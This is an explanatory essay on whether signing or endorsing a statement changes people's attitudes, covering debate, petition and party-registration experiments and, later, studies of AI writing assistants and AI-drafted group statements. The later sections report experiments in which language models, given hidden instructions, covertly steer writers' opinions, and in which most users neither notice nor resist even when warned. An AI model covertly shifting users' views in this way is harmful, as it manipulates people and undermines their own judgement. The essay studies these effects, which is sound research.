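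The accuracy prizes were meant to discourage this. If debaters were only playing a part, raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros should have narrowed the gap. The larger prize made no visible difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to about 5.0. The drop was not significant, but it could mean that some of the original gap came from debaters playing a part.

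The prizes were a weaker check than the sums suggest, because the scoring rule hardly punishes small exaggerations. The expected loss is the square of the exaggeration. If a debater privately puts a statement at 50 per cent and reports 53.6, which is about the average shift, her chance of winning falls by

0.036² = 0.0013.

That is worth about 6 cents when the prize is 50 euros, and only if the researchers draw that answer. An exaggeration of 20 points would cost 2 euros. So the prizes are better evidence against large exaggerations by a few people than against small ones by everyone. The instructions, which told debaters that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, may have encouraged honesty more than the money did.

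The survey on the second day is better evidence. Most of the debates were over by then and nobody had a speech to prepare on those motions, yet the gap in factual beliefs remained. The surveys before and after each debate used different statements, so debaters weren't just repeating answers they had given in character. Of the debaters who tried to guess the study's purpose, about a fifth were right, and excluding them made little difference to the gaps before the debate.

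Another possibility is that debaters really did change their beliefs, because conviction helps them persuade others. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly, since a sincere speaker has nothing to hide. Accuracy prizes can't rule this out, because someone who has fooled herself will report her new belief honestly. Debaters whose opening beliefs suited the side they drew did score slightly higher with the judges, though the evidence is weak (p was just under .10).

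Two of the researchers found a similar effect in a laboratory (*Persuasion and self persuasion*, 2020). People who learned that they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident that they had done well on an intelligence test, even when they had to bet on it. If people convince themselves in order to persuade others, a resident who signs a statement in private has little reason to convince herself of it, but she would have more if the organisers asked her to win over her neighbours.

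## Signing a petition and registering with a party

The essay writers and debaters had to come up with arguments for their assigned side. People who sign a petition usually don't have to, and neither would a resident who approves a draft that a model wrote for her. If a signature alone changes what she thinks, self-persuasion is an unlikely explanation. The attitudes of the Swedish participants who only read out an altered answer also shifted, but unlike petition signers, they thought the position was their own.

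Most of the experiments below test whether people who have received a small request become more willing to grant a large one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. They measure what people agree to do next, which isn't the same as their attitude. A field experiment on party registration in Connecticut comes closer to measuring attitudes, because the researchers asked people about their politics months later.

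### A phone call about soap

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the two classic experiments in 1966. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post for psychology teachers, uses the original article to correct some of what textbooks say about it.

In the first experiment, a man claiming to represent a consumers' group phoned three groups of women in Palo Alto, California. He asked the first group to answer a few questions about household soaps and put the questions to those who agreed. He asked the second group the same thing, but told those who agreed that he was only lining people up and would call back if he needed them. He described the survey to the third group without asking them for anything. Three days later, all these women and a fourth group who hadn't had the first call received a much larger request, to let five or six men into their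 homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

| First phone call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Request to take part, then questions | 52.8% |
| Request to take part, no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey, no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

Freedman and Fraser grouped all the women by what the caller had asked them, whether or not they agreed. About a third of the women in the first two groups refused to answer questions about soap, and none of them later accepted the visit. So among the women who answered, about 79 per cent accepted the visit (52.8 divided by two-thirds).

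Comparing that 79 per cent with the 22 per cent in the fourth group would exaggerate the effect, because women who refused to answer questions about soap would probably also have refused to let six strangers into the house. If none of them would have agreed to the visit, the 22 per cent in the fourth group all came from the two-thirds who would have answered the questions, so the rate among those women was 33 per cent. Answering the questions raised that rate to 79 per cent, a gain of 46 points among those women and 31 points across all women.

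Agreeing to the survey without answering any questions had much less effect. Judging from the percentages, each group probably had 36 women, which would mean the second and third groups differed by two women. This is some reason to doubt that agreeing alone does much, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

### A very large sign

Freedman and Fraser's second experiment included actual signatures. The researchers visited every third or fourth house along blocks in Palo Alto and assigned each block at random to one condition. They asked some residents to put a three-inch sign in a window, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. They asked others to sign a petition to California's senators on one of those subjects. A control group received no first visit.

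Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know what anyone had been asked before, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in people's front gardens for seven to ten days. The sign would hide most of the house. Of the people who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76 per cent agreed, compared with about 47 per cent of those who had received one of the other three requests, including both petitions, and fewer than 20 per cent of the control group.

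Freedman and Fraser concluded that a first request made people more compliant with a second, even when the two differed in both subject and task. This makes the result harder to use as evidence of attitude change. Signing a petition about California's beauty gives a person no new reason to care about road safety, so if it makes her more willing to accept a road-safety sign, the cause is probably something more general. She may have come to think of herself as someone who supports good causes, or she may have got used to saying yes to campaigners.

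The higher figure for the matching sign could reflect some extra concern about driving, but this is uncertain because the final analysis included only 112 people, or about 22 per condition. Neighbours also tend to resemble one another, so assigning whole blocks makes the result less precise than assigning the same number of people individually.

The article reports only that the four rates of agreement to the small request were similar. Textbook accounts sometimes claim that nearly everyone agreed, but Macmillan Learning could not find that in the article. As in the soap experiment, the percentages include people who refused the small request, and we don't know how many people in the petition groups signed anything. The researchers didn't ask anyone how much they cared about safe driving, before or after.

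### How large the effect usually is

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments), found a foot-in-the-door correlation of only 0.17, even under the best conditions. If about half of all people agree to the large request, that correlation means roughly 59 per cent agree when a small request comes first and 41 per cent when it doesn't. In the road-safety experiment, where the rates were 76 and 20 per cent, the correlation was about 0.56, more than three times as large.

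The meta-analysis also found that the effect depends on the topic being prosocial, meaning that most people would call it a good cause. Safe driving is prosocial, but closing a high street to cars may not be, at least to shopkeepers who expect to lose customers. People can refuse to support a contested policy without feeling mean, so signing once may not make the next request harder to refuse.

The delay between the two requests made no difference to the size of the effect. This suggests the effect isn't just momentary good humour, but it can't show how long an attitude lasts, because nobody measured attitudes. The effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, which fits self-perception theory.

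The soap experiment would be hard to repeat in its original form because few women today would let a group of strange men search their cupboards after just a phone call. If almost everyone refuses, the experiment is unlikely to detect any effect of a first request. Macmillan Learning therefore suggests that testing the same idea with a different request may be more informative.

*Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) tested whether asking people to sign a petition first makes them more likely to comply with a request to donate. The researchers emailed 1,008 people an invitation to a humanitarian campaign's website. Some visitors saw a petition and then a donation request, while others saw only the donation request. The petition increased compliance with the request. The test was large and randomised, in a setting much like an online consultation, but the donation request came on the page right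 after the petition. Visitors who had just signed could still have been in the mood to help, without thinking any differently about the cause.

### Does signing change how people see themselves?

Self-perception theory could explain why people who have signed a petition go on to grant larger requests, but this behaviour has many other possible causes. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the experiments and several earlier meta-analyses and found support for six processes: self-perception, a wish to be consistent, a sense of commitment, conformity, attributions (the explanations people find for behaviour), and reactance (the urge to push back against pressure). Burger argued that these processes combine, so the overall effect depends on which are at work in a particular situation.

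Only some of these involve a new opinion. A woman who signed a petition two weeks ago might accept the ugly sign because she would feel silly refusing, even though she cares no more about road safety than before. Another might accept it because signing made her notice that she does care. Both count as a "yes", so the percentages don't show how often each reason applied.

Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, examined the role of self-image more directly. In their first study, they asked some students to sign a letter to the president in favour of aid for the homeless. A few days later, they phoned students to ask for help with a food drive. Among students with a clear and stable picture of themselves, those who had agreed to the first request were more likely to help.

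This suggests that self-image matters, but it fits self-perception theory less well than it first appears to. A student with a clear self-image should have less to learn from her own signature than one without. People with a clear self-image may care more about living up to it, in which case the result would be as much about consistency as about self-perception. Burger and Guadagno also couldn't assign students to have a clear self-image, so some other trait that goes with it may explain the result.

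### A reminder from the election office

Researchers can't force people to sign a petition or register with a party, but they can make it easier for a randomly chosen group. They can then ask people what they think to test whether the endorsement changed their attitudes. In *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs*, Gerber, Huber and Washington (2009) did this with party registration before Connecticut's 2008 presidential primary, in which only people registered with a party could help choose its candidate.

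In January the researchers phoned voters aged 18 to 49 who were registered to vote but belonged to no party. They found 1,540 who did not call themselves Democrats or Republicans but, when pressed, said they felt closer to one of the two. A random half of them received a letter, written in cooperation with state election officials. It told them when the primary was and that they had to join a party to vote in it, and it enclosed a blank form. It did not mention any candidate or argue for either party.

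By June, 15.5 per cent of the Democratic leaners who had received the letter were registered as Democrats, compared with 6.4 per cent of those who had not. Among Republican leaners, the figures for registering as Republicans were 7.0 and 3.0 per cent. The letter worked better on Democratic leaners, perhaps because the Democratic contest between Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton was much closer than the Republican one.

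The researchers repeated their survey in June and reached about a third of the original leaners. The letter had no visible effect on who answered, so the comparison between the two groups should be fair. Among those who answered, the letter raised registration with the party they leaned towards by 7.2 percentage points. Turnout in the primary was 3.3 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

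### Parties, politicians and policies

The table shows the letter's effect on their June answers, adjusted for their January answers and voting records. A positive number means people moved closer to the party they already leaned towards. The intervals and effect sizes come from the standard errors and standard deviations that Gerber and colleagues report.

| Answers in June | Effect of the letter | 95% interval | Effect size (d) |
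|---|---|---|---|
| Called themselves a member of the party's camp | 7.3 points | −0.5 to 15.1 | 0.18 |
| Strength of party identification (1 to 7) | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Votes and opinions of the parties (−4 to 6) | 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Policies and the economy (−8 to 8) | −0.05 | −0.50 to 0.39 | −0.01 |

A plain letter about voting rules made people slightly more partisan when measured over four months later. That follow-up is much longer than in the Swedish survey or the debating tournaments. The letter did not make people agree more with their party about policy, and the interval for that measure rules out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

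The third row combines four answers, and the letter had a statistically significant effect on only one of them individually. People who had received the letter were about 8 points more likely to report that they had voted for their party's candidate in 2000, even after the researchers allowed for what the same people had said about that vote in January. The letter couldn't have changed a vote cast eight years earlier, but it may have changed how people remembered it, just as Bem and McConnell's essay writers misremembered their old opinions. Or it may have made some people more inclined to claim a party loyalty they had been vague about before.

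The effects on the other three answers were in the expected direction but imprecise. People were slightly more likely to plan to vote for their party's candidate (3 points), and their opinions of each party moved by about a tenth of a step on five-step scales. When Gerber and colleagues added President Bush and Congress to the combined measure, the result was no longer significant by the usual standard, and adding former presidents Reagan and Carter did not make it significant again.

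The last row also covers less than its name suggests, because only two of its four questions were about policy. One asked about keeping troops in Iraq until the mission was complete, and the other about taxing high earners to fund health care for people without insurance. The other two asked whether the economy and unemployment had got better or worse. Gerber and colleagues point out that people probably already had firm opinions on these subjects, and that party loyalty may take longer than a few months to change anyone's views. It might also work differently on a new issue. Someone who had never thought about closing the high street has no long-held opinion on it, so the null result on Iraq is only moderately reassuring that her views would not shift.

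### The few people who registered because of the letter

The letter's average effects look small partly because most people ignored it. If only 7 people in 100 register because of the letter and nobody else changes, any shift in those 7 is averaged over all 100. As with the altered answers in the Swedish survey, dividing the average effect by the share of people whose behaviour changed gives an estimate for those people alone. This assumes that the letter affected attitudes only by getting people to register, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction.

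Dividing the letter's effect on party identification by its effect on registration gives 7.3/7.2, or about 101 per cent. If the assumption held exactly, practically everyone who registered because of the letter would also have begun to call themselves a Democrat or a Republican because of it. This could happen, since someone whose voter record now lists her as a Democrat might answer "Democrat" simply because she is registered as one. Much of the apparent change in identity would then be people accurately reporting their registration.

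The same calculation for votes and opinions of the parties gives 0.293/0.072, or about 4.1 points on a ten-point scale. That is more than two standard deviations, which is hard to believe as the effect of filling in a form for a few minutes. Either chance inflated the average effect, or the letter also influenced people who didn't register.

Gerber and colleagues wanted to know how partisanship affects political opinions, so they instead divided the effect on opinions by the number of people who came to identify with their party. Their estimate was 3.9 points for each such person, with a margin of error from about −1 to 9. This is the estimated effect of identifying as a Democrat or a Republican, not of signing the form.

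### What else the letter may have done

Some evidence suggests that the letter influenced people who didn't register. The researchers also sent it to voters who felt close to neither party. In June, those who had received it were 11.6 points more likely than the others to say they were still independents who leaned neither way, or 9.4 points after adjusting for age and voting history. This comparison included only 210 people, so the difference could be a fluke, but these voters had no way to register as more independent than before. Gerber and colleagues suggest that considering whether to join a party and deciding against it can also strengthen a person's existing identity.

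In a consultation, a resident who reads the draft, thinks about it and declines to sign may end up more firmly against the closure than if nobody had asked her. If signing makes some residents more favourable and refusing makes others less so, the average opinion could stay the same while residents' views move further apart. Nobody tested this in Connecticut with policy statements, so it is only an inference.

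Registered party members might also have received more campaign material, which could have persuaded them. Gerber and colleagues think this is unlikely. Connecticut updated its voter file only near the end of April, which left the parties little time to write to new members before the June survey. People who received the letter also didn't report more contact with campaigns than anyone else.

Voting in the primary could also have changed people's attitudes. Gerber and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, because Clinton and Obama had similar politics and choosing between them did not commit a voter to any particular opinion. But voting in a Democratic primary is still a somewhat public act on the party's behalf, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of registering. The researchers call their preferred mechanism cognitive dissonance, but they say in a footnote that self-perception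 would also explain the results and that they don't choose between the two.

In the final article, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2010, Gerber and colleagues wrote that the letter "appears to have caused" stronger partisan identity and a shift in opinions of candidates. Their earlier working paper had left out "appears". The more careful wording suits results whose confidence intervals nearly reach zero. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of public policy, makes a broader point in its summary, *Understanding the Connection Between Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs*. Governments and other organisations often ask people to declare which group they belong to, and the asking itself may affect their attitudes.

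### From a party form to a consultation

Signing a group statement is like registering with a party in that both are voluntary, neither requires any arguments, and most of the people who sign are already inclined to agree. But registration also gives a person a continuing status with a well-known name. A newly registered Democrat remains one until she changes her registration, and she is reminded of it at every election. The resident who signs a statement about weekend closures gains no such status unless the organisers start calling her a supporter.

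The experiments therefore suggest that signing would change what she does and how she describes herself before any change in her view of the policy. She might be readier to attend a meeting, put a poster in her window or say that she belongs to the group in favour. She could do all of that and still rate the closure a 4. The organisers would be wrong to take her poster as evidence that the statement had persuaded her, just as it would be wrong to infer someone's opinion about road safety from a sign on their lawn.

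None of these experiments separates the effect of signing from the effect of reading the petition. In the road-safety experiment, people in the petition groups met a campaigner and heard about a cause, while the control group had no first visit. In the online fund-raising experiment, people who went straight to the donation request did not see the petition. Even the modest effect on later favours may therefore come partly from hearing about the cause. The soap experiment included a group who only heard a description, but nobody signed anything, and the women who merely agreed to help differed little from that group.

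## Writing with an AI that has an opinion

Writing with an AI assistant involves more than signing a petition but less than writing an essay alone. The assistant suggests how a sentence might continue, and the writer accepts the suggestion, changes it or types something else. If most of the suggestions favour one side, she may end up arguing for a position that she didn't set out to defend and that nobody assigned to her.

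In large experiments, people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant ended up closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. In one experiment, they also shifted more than people who read the assistant's arguments as a list. But accepting suggestions may not have caused the shift, because people who accepted none shifted too.

### Is social media good for society?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. Hidden instructions made the model praise social media for one group and criticise it for the other. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey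 text at the cursor, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key.

The suggestions had a large effect on what people wrote (d = 0.5). Both groups that wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue their assistant's side. The effect on attitudes was less than half as large. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted attitudes by about as much in the other direction (d = 0.19).

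Some people may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Those who took less than 160 seconds wrote the most one-sided texts, but the texts of people who took four to six minutes also clearly favoured the assistant's side. On average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help, and only 11.5 per cent came entirely from the model.

Stating an opinion beforehand might have committed people to it, so the researchers waited until the end to ask what people had believed before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but the people who had used an assistant remembered theirs as about 0.14 standard deviations closer to its side. The essay writers in Bem and McConnell's experiment made the same kind of mistake. In the assistant study, current attitudes had shifted by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so asking people how far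 they had moved would have missed most of the change.

### More issues and a list of arguments

In March 2026, some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger test in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards everyone answered a question about testing that the researchers had hidden among questions on other subjects.

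On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had seen suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's side than the control group. That difference is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It is as large as the immediate effect across all altered answers in the Swedish policy survey and nearly twice the effect of the tuition-fee essays. These comparisons are rough because how much people's attitudes change depends heavily on the topic.

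In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned left on some issues and right on others. The researchers had measured attitudes weeks earlier, so they could see how far each person moved. People who saw suggestions moved towards the model's side, while the control group didn't.

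The earlier ratings make it unlikely that the groups simply differed from the start. Using four issues makes it less likely that the 2023 result was specific to social media. But Dolan doesn't report the shift for each issue, and the debating tournaments showed that an average can hide large differences between topics.

### Accepting an argument or only reading it

The comparison with the group that read a list is the closest anyone has come to separating the effect of writing with suggestions from the effect of reading arguments. According to Dolan, people who saw the suggestions while writing changed their attitudes more than people who saw the list, although he doesn't say how much more. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the people can't easily explain the result.

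But the groups differed in more than whether they could accept text. People given the list saw it once, before they started writing, and could skim it. People given suggestions kept getting them while they worked out what to say, and each one continued the sentence they had just typed. They may have read the suggestions more carefully than the other group read the list.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a similar assistant, and replayed each session to help the writer remember it. Several said the suggestions were hard to ignore. One described stopping to compose the next thought, seeing a sentence appear and reading that instead. The researchers also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant spent about four minutes on their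 text, and suggestions were on the screen for nearly two of those minutes.

About 30 per cent of the people who saw suggestions in the testing experiment didn't accept a single word, yet their attitudes also shifted. Williams-Ceci concludes that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. This is plausible, but people who chose to accept nothing may have differed from the rest. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of what it suggested. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing were probably more opposed to testing than average, and comparing them with the whole control group would make their shift look smaller than it was.

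They may also have rejected suggestions and then made the same points in their own words. One of Bhat's participants described rejecting a suggestion and then wanting to put a personal spin on it. The software would not count a reworded suggestion as accepted, even though its argument ended up in the text.

The opposite comparison is just as risky. Jakesch and colleagues found that the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, and took this as a sign that accepting suggestions had changed their minds. But people also accept suggestions because they already agree, just as residents who like a statement are the most likely to sign it. So those who accepted the most suggestions would have been closer to the model's position even if nobody had changed their mind.

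Dividing the average effect by the share of people who accepted something, as with the altered survey answers, doesn't work well here. In the 2023 experiment, about three-quarters of people accepted at least some text, so the calculation would give them a d of 0.22/0.75, or about 0.29. But this assumes that the suggestions didn't affect anyone who accepted nothing, and the testing experiment suggests they did.

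To settle this, researchers would have to randomise whether people can accept suggested text. Everyone would see suggestions at the cursor while writing, but one group could insert them with the tab key and the other could only read them. The researchers would compare everyone in both groups, including people who never pressed the key and people who retyped suggestions by hand. They might need to write the suggestions in advance, because a model's suggestions depend on what each person has typed, so the two groups would soon be reading different arguments.

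### Starting from someone else's reasons

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments weren't designed to identify a cause. She listed cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as possibilities. In biased scanning, arguments for one side come to mind more easily.

The interviews by Bhat and colleagues fit the last of these best. The debaters looked for reasons on one side themselves, but here the assistant supplied them. Writers then considered whether they agreed with a suggestion instead of what they thought about the subject. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". A writer can agree with every sentence and still end up with a more one-sided text than she would have written alone.

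Writers often added their own examples to the model's suggestions. One accepted a general sentence from the model about social media connecting people around the world, then felt a need to explain why and wrote about personal experience. Producing evidence for the model's claim could lead to self-persuasion, even if the writer would never have thought of the claim.

Even people who disagreed with the assistant often wrote about the subjects it raised, if only to argue against them. In the 2023 data, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Bhat and colleagues found that people wrote more about a topic if they had seen more suggestions about it. This is weaker evidence of influence because the model was continuing what people had already begun, so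 someone who started a sentence about bullying would see suggestions about bullying.

Jakesch and colleagues doubted that arguments alone explained the change in attitudes, because they expected arguments to work gradually and people's texts favoured the model's view from the first sentence. But they tracked only the texts over time, and measured attitudes once, at the end. A text can favour the model's view from the start because the first suggestion did, even if the writer's attitude changes slowly or not at all.

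Steered suggestions may also affect decisions about people. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid, and liked* describes an experiment in which people evaluating job candidates offered Jennifer a lower salary than John. The gap largely disappeared when the assistant suggested words about analytical ability and confidence. The researchers say the suggestions worked by changing the words evaluators used, not by persuading them. The salary offers alone can't confirm this, because evaluators who had become convinced that Jennifer was competent would also have offered her more.

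### Few people noticed, and warnings didn't clearly help

In the 2023 experiment, 30 per cent of the people whose views the model contradicted said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 per cent of those it agreed with. In the newer experiments, about three-quarters of those who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

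These answers don't prove that the influence was unconscious. In the 2023 experiment, people judged the suggestions after the attitude survey, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally call it reasonable. Denials of influence are stronger evidence. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed denied any influence, reasoning that they had turned down some of the suggestions. But rejecting suggestions gave writers no control over which ideas the model left out.

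In the second of the newer experiments, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right afterwards. Neither message clearly reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan, more carefully, that informing people of the bias "didn't reliably reduce" its influence.

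Her wording is safer. If the 1,097 people were split evenly between a control group and three groups with suggestions, each group had about 275. If the shift was about as large as in 2023 (d = 0.2), a simple comparison would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect of a warning that halved it. The earlier attitude ratings would have made the test more sensitive, but a modest benefit could still have been missed.

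A suspicion of bias does seem to protect people in conversation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried over three rounds to persuade people of the view most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. This may be because people in a conversation can discount what the other side tells them. A suggestion at the cursor continues the writer's own sentence, which may make it harder to treat as somebody else's argument. No experiment has tested this difference directly.

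### Approving a draft of your own opinion

Autocomplete differs from a consultation, where a resident gives her opinion first and then approves a finished draft. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a consultation in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals, chosen at random from a hundred, by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. A model then wrote a new paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the original paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

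People edited the model's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. But readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme in the model's version, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated the writers' confidence 7.8 points higher. Most writers had said they wouldn't want to seem more extreme.

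Warnings made no clear difference here either. In a second study, the researchers told some of 669 new writers about these tendencies before they edited the draft and again before they chose between the two versions. The warned writers edited the model's text and preferred it about as often as those who saw no warning.

A third study used software to pick the draft that should best match the strength of the writer's own opinion. This cut the exaggeration by about 55 per cent, but the share of people who preferred the model's paragraph to their own also fell, from 59 to 49 per cent. This was probably because the selected drafts made them sound less clear and confident.

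The experiment tested how readers see writers, so it doesn't show whether the writers came to hold the stronger view. Self-perception theory suggests that they might, if they later took the approved paragraph as evidence of what they thought. Writing their own version first should have given them some protection against this. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. Röttger's participants also wrote first, and still mostly preferred the model's version.

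Models don't always make opinions sound stronger. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on a model were 69 per cent more likely to stay neutral than those by people without access to one. This finding, too, is about the texts, not what people believed afterwards. If participants chose how much to rely on the model, those without a firm opinion may have relied on it most.

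### Reversed choices between two AI answers

Companies that train chatbots often pay people to compare two answers and choose the better one, then use those choices to adjust the model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing this work notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the comparisons, the page for explaining their choice showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected.

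In 91 per cent of the 200 reversals, people didn't say anything was wrong. Participants in the Swedish survey on policies accepted only about half of the altered answers. The difference may have little to do with AI. Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar texts that meant little to them, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side again. The Swedish participants could press a button to change an answer, whereas Wu counted a reversal as detected only if people said in their written reasons that they hadn't selected that answer.

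The 91 per cent also exaggerates how often people adopted the other answer as their own. Only 21 per cent of the explanations drew on the answer in front of them. Another 34.5 per cent drew on the one they had really chosen, and 35.5 per cent were too vague to tell. Someone who gives reasons for her real choice may have barely looked at the page, in which case she hasn't endorsed the wrong answer at all. (Language models did most of this sorting, with some checking by hand.)

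Wu writes that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but cites only the earlier experiments on faces and voting as evidence. Wu's own experiment did not test for later change, because participants never compared the same answers again. Repeating the swapped pairs a week later, mixed with untouched ones, would show whether people had moved towards the answers they first rejected. With faces, this kind of shift was gone after about two weeks.

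### Nobody has followed the writers up

None of these co-writing studies measured people's attitudes again on a later day. Jakesch and colleagues guessed that the shift was "likely transient" and left the question to future research. They contacted their participants again to explain what the assistant had done, and 1,469 people completed that debriefing, so a follow-up survey would have been practical. In both of the newer experiments, the researchers measured attitudes shortly after the writing, and in the second they had also measured them weeks before it.

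The economics experiment on persuasion by conversation with an AI would be the natural comparison, but it can't be used to estimate persistence because the researchers repeated their question straight after the third round. The Swedish policy survey is a rougher guide. Across all altered answers, between 36 and 60 per cent of the immediate shift remained after a week. If the shift of nearly half a point on standardised testing faded at the same rate, between about 0.2 and 0.3 points would be left. It might fade faster, because the Swedish participants believed they had held the position all along, or more slowly, because people who write with an assistant come away with arguments they can remember.

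A follow-up would also have to be larger than the original experiments. If half of the 2023 shift remained, d would be about 0.1. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group at the final survey, about three times as many as Jakesch and colleagues had.

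## When an AI drafts the group's statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that does roughly what the city does in the high-street example. It collects people's opinions, drafts a group statement and asks members how much they agree with it. Groups that used it ended up less divided. But everyone who read a statement also had to judge it, so the experiments can't show whether endorsing the text changed anyone's mind or reading it was enough.

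In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, an AI system they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. They developed and tested it in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

### From private opinions to a final vote

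In the main experiments, groups of about five people spent an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They began by rating how far they agreed with a short position on each one. Each question then took about 15 minutes:

1. Members privately wrote down their opinion and usually their reasons, in 65 words on average.
2. A language model used these paragraphs to write 16 candidate statements. A smaller model predicted how each member would rank them, and the software counted the predicted rankings like votes to pick a winner. It ran this process several times, so members had several statements to judge.
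3. Members rated how far they agreed with each statement and how well argued it was, then ranked the statements.
4. They received the statement that the group had ranked highest and privately wrote a critique of it.
5. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, and members rated and ranked those too.
6. They chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one, then answered a few questions about whether their views had changed.

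After the third question, members rated their positions again. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they never talked to one another.

People seem to have read the drafts with some care. They preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but only some revised statements used them, and groups ranked those statements higher.

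The rating question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", and answering yes requires more than ratifying it. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe common ground as something people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A resident who dislikes the street closure could accept a statement in that sense, but she would have to say no when asked if she personally agrees. If self-perception theory is right, asking for personal agreement also makes her more likely to later take her answer as evidence of what she thinks.

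### A small move towards the majority

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group of five split four to one scores 80 minus 20, or 60 points. In the three main experiments, the average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

When one person in a group of five changes sides, the score changes by 40 points. An average rise of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one extra person joining the larger side in every five groups, or one person in 25. The score doesn't count shifts in opinion that stop short of changing sides, so opinions may have moved more than this.

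Members disagreed at the start in about 77 per cent of the discussions. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of those, depending on the experiment, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Random changes would have favoured the minority, because in a group split four to one, four people could drift to the minority's side and only one could drift the other way. So something other than chance was moving people towards the majority.

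The drafts don't seem to have caused this by ignoring the minority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the initial statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority didn't move further towards it. Tessler and colleagues concluded that people were responding to the content of the statements, not to mere exposure to the majority's view. But if the content was responsible, statements that leaned further towards the majority should probably have moved people further. The result fits at least as well with people simply learning which way their group leaned.

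The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and the researchers found some evidence of a common shift on five. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. On asylum, people moved towards the side that had been less popular overall, so they can't all have been following the general majority. These analyses were exploratory, and the article doesn't describe a comparison group that discussed the nine questions without the machine.

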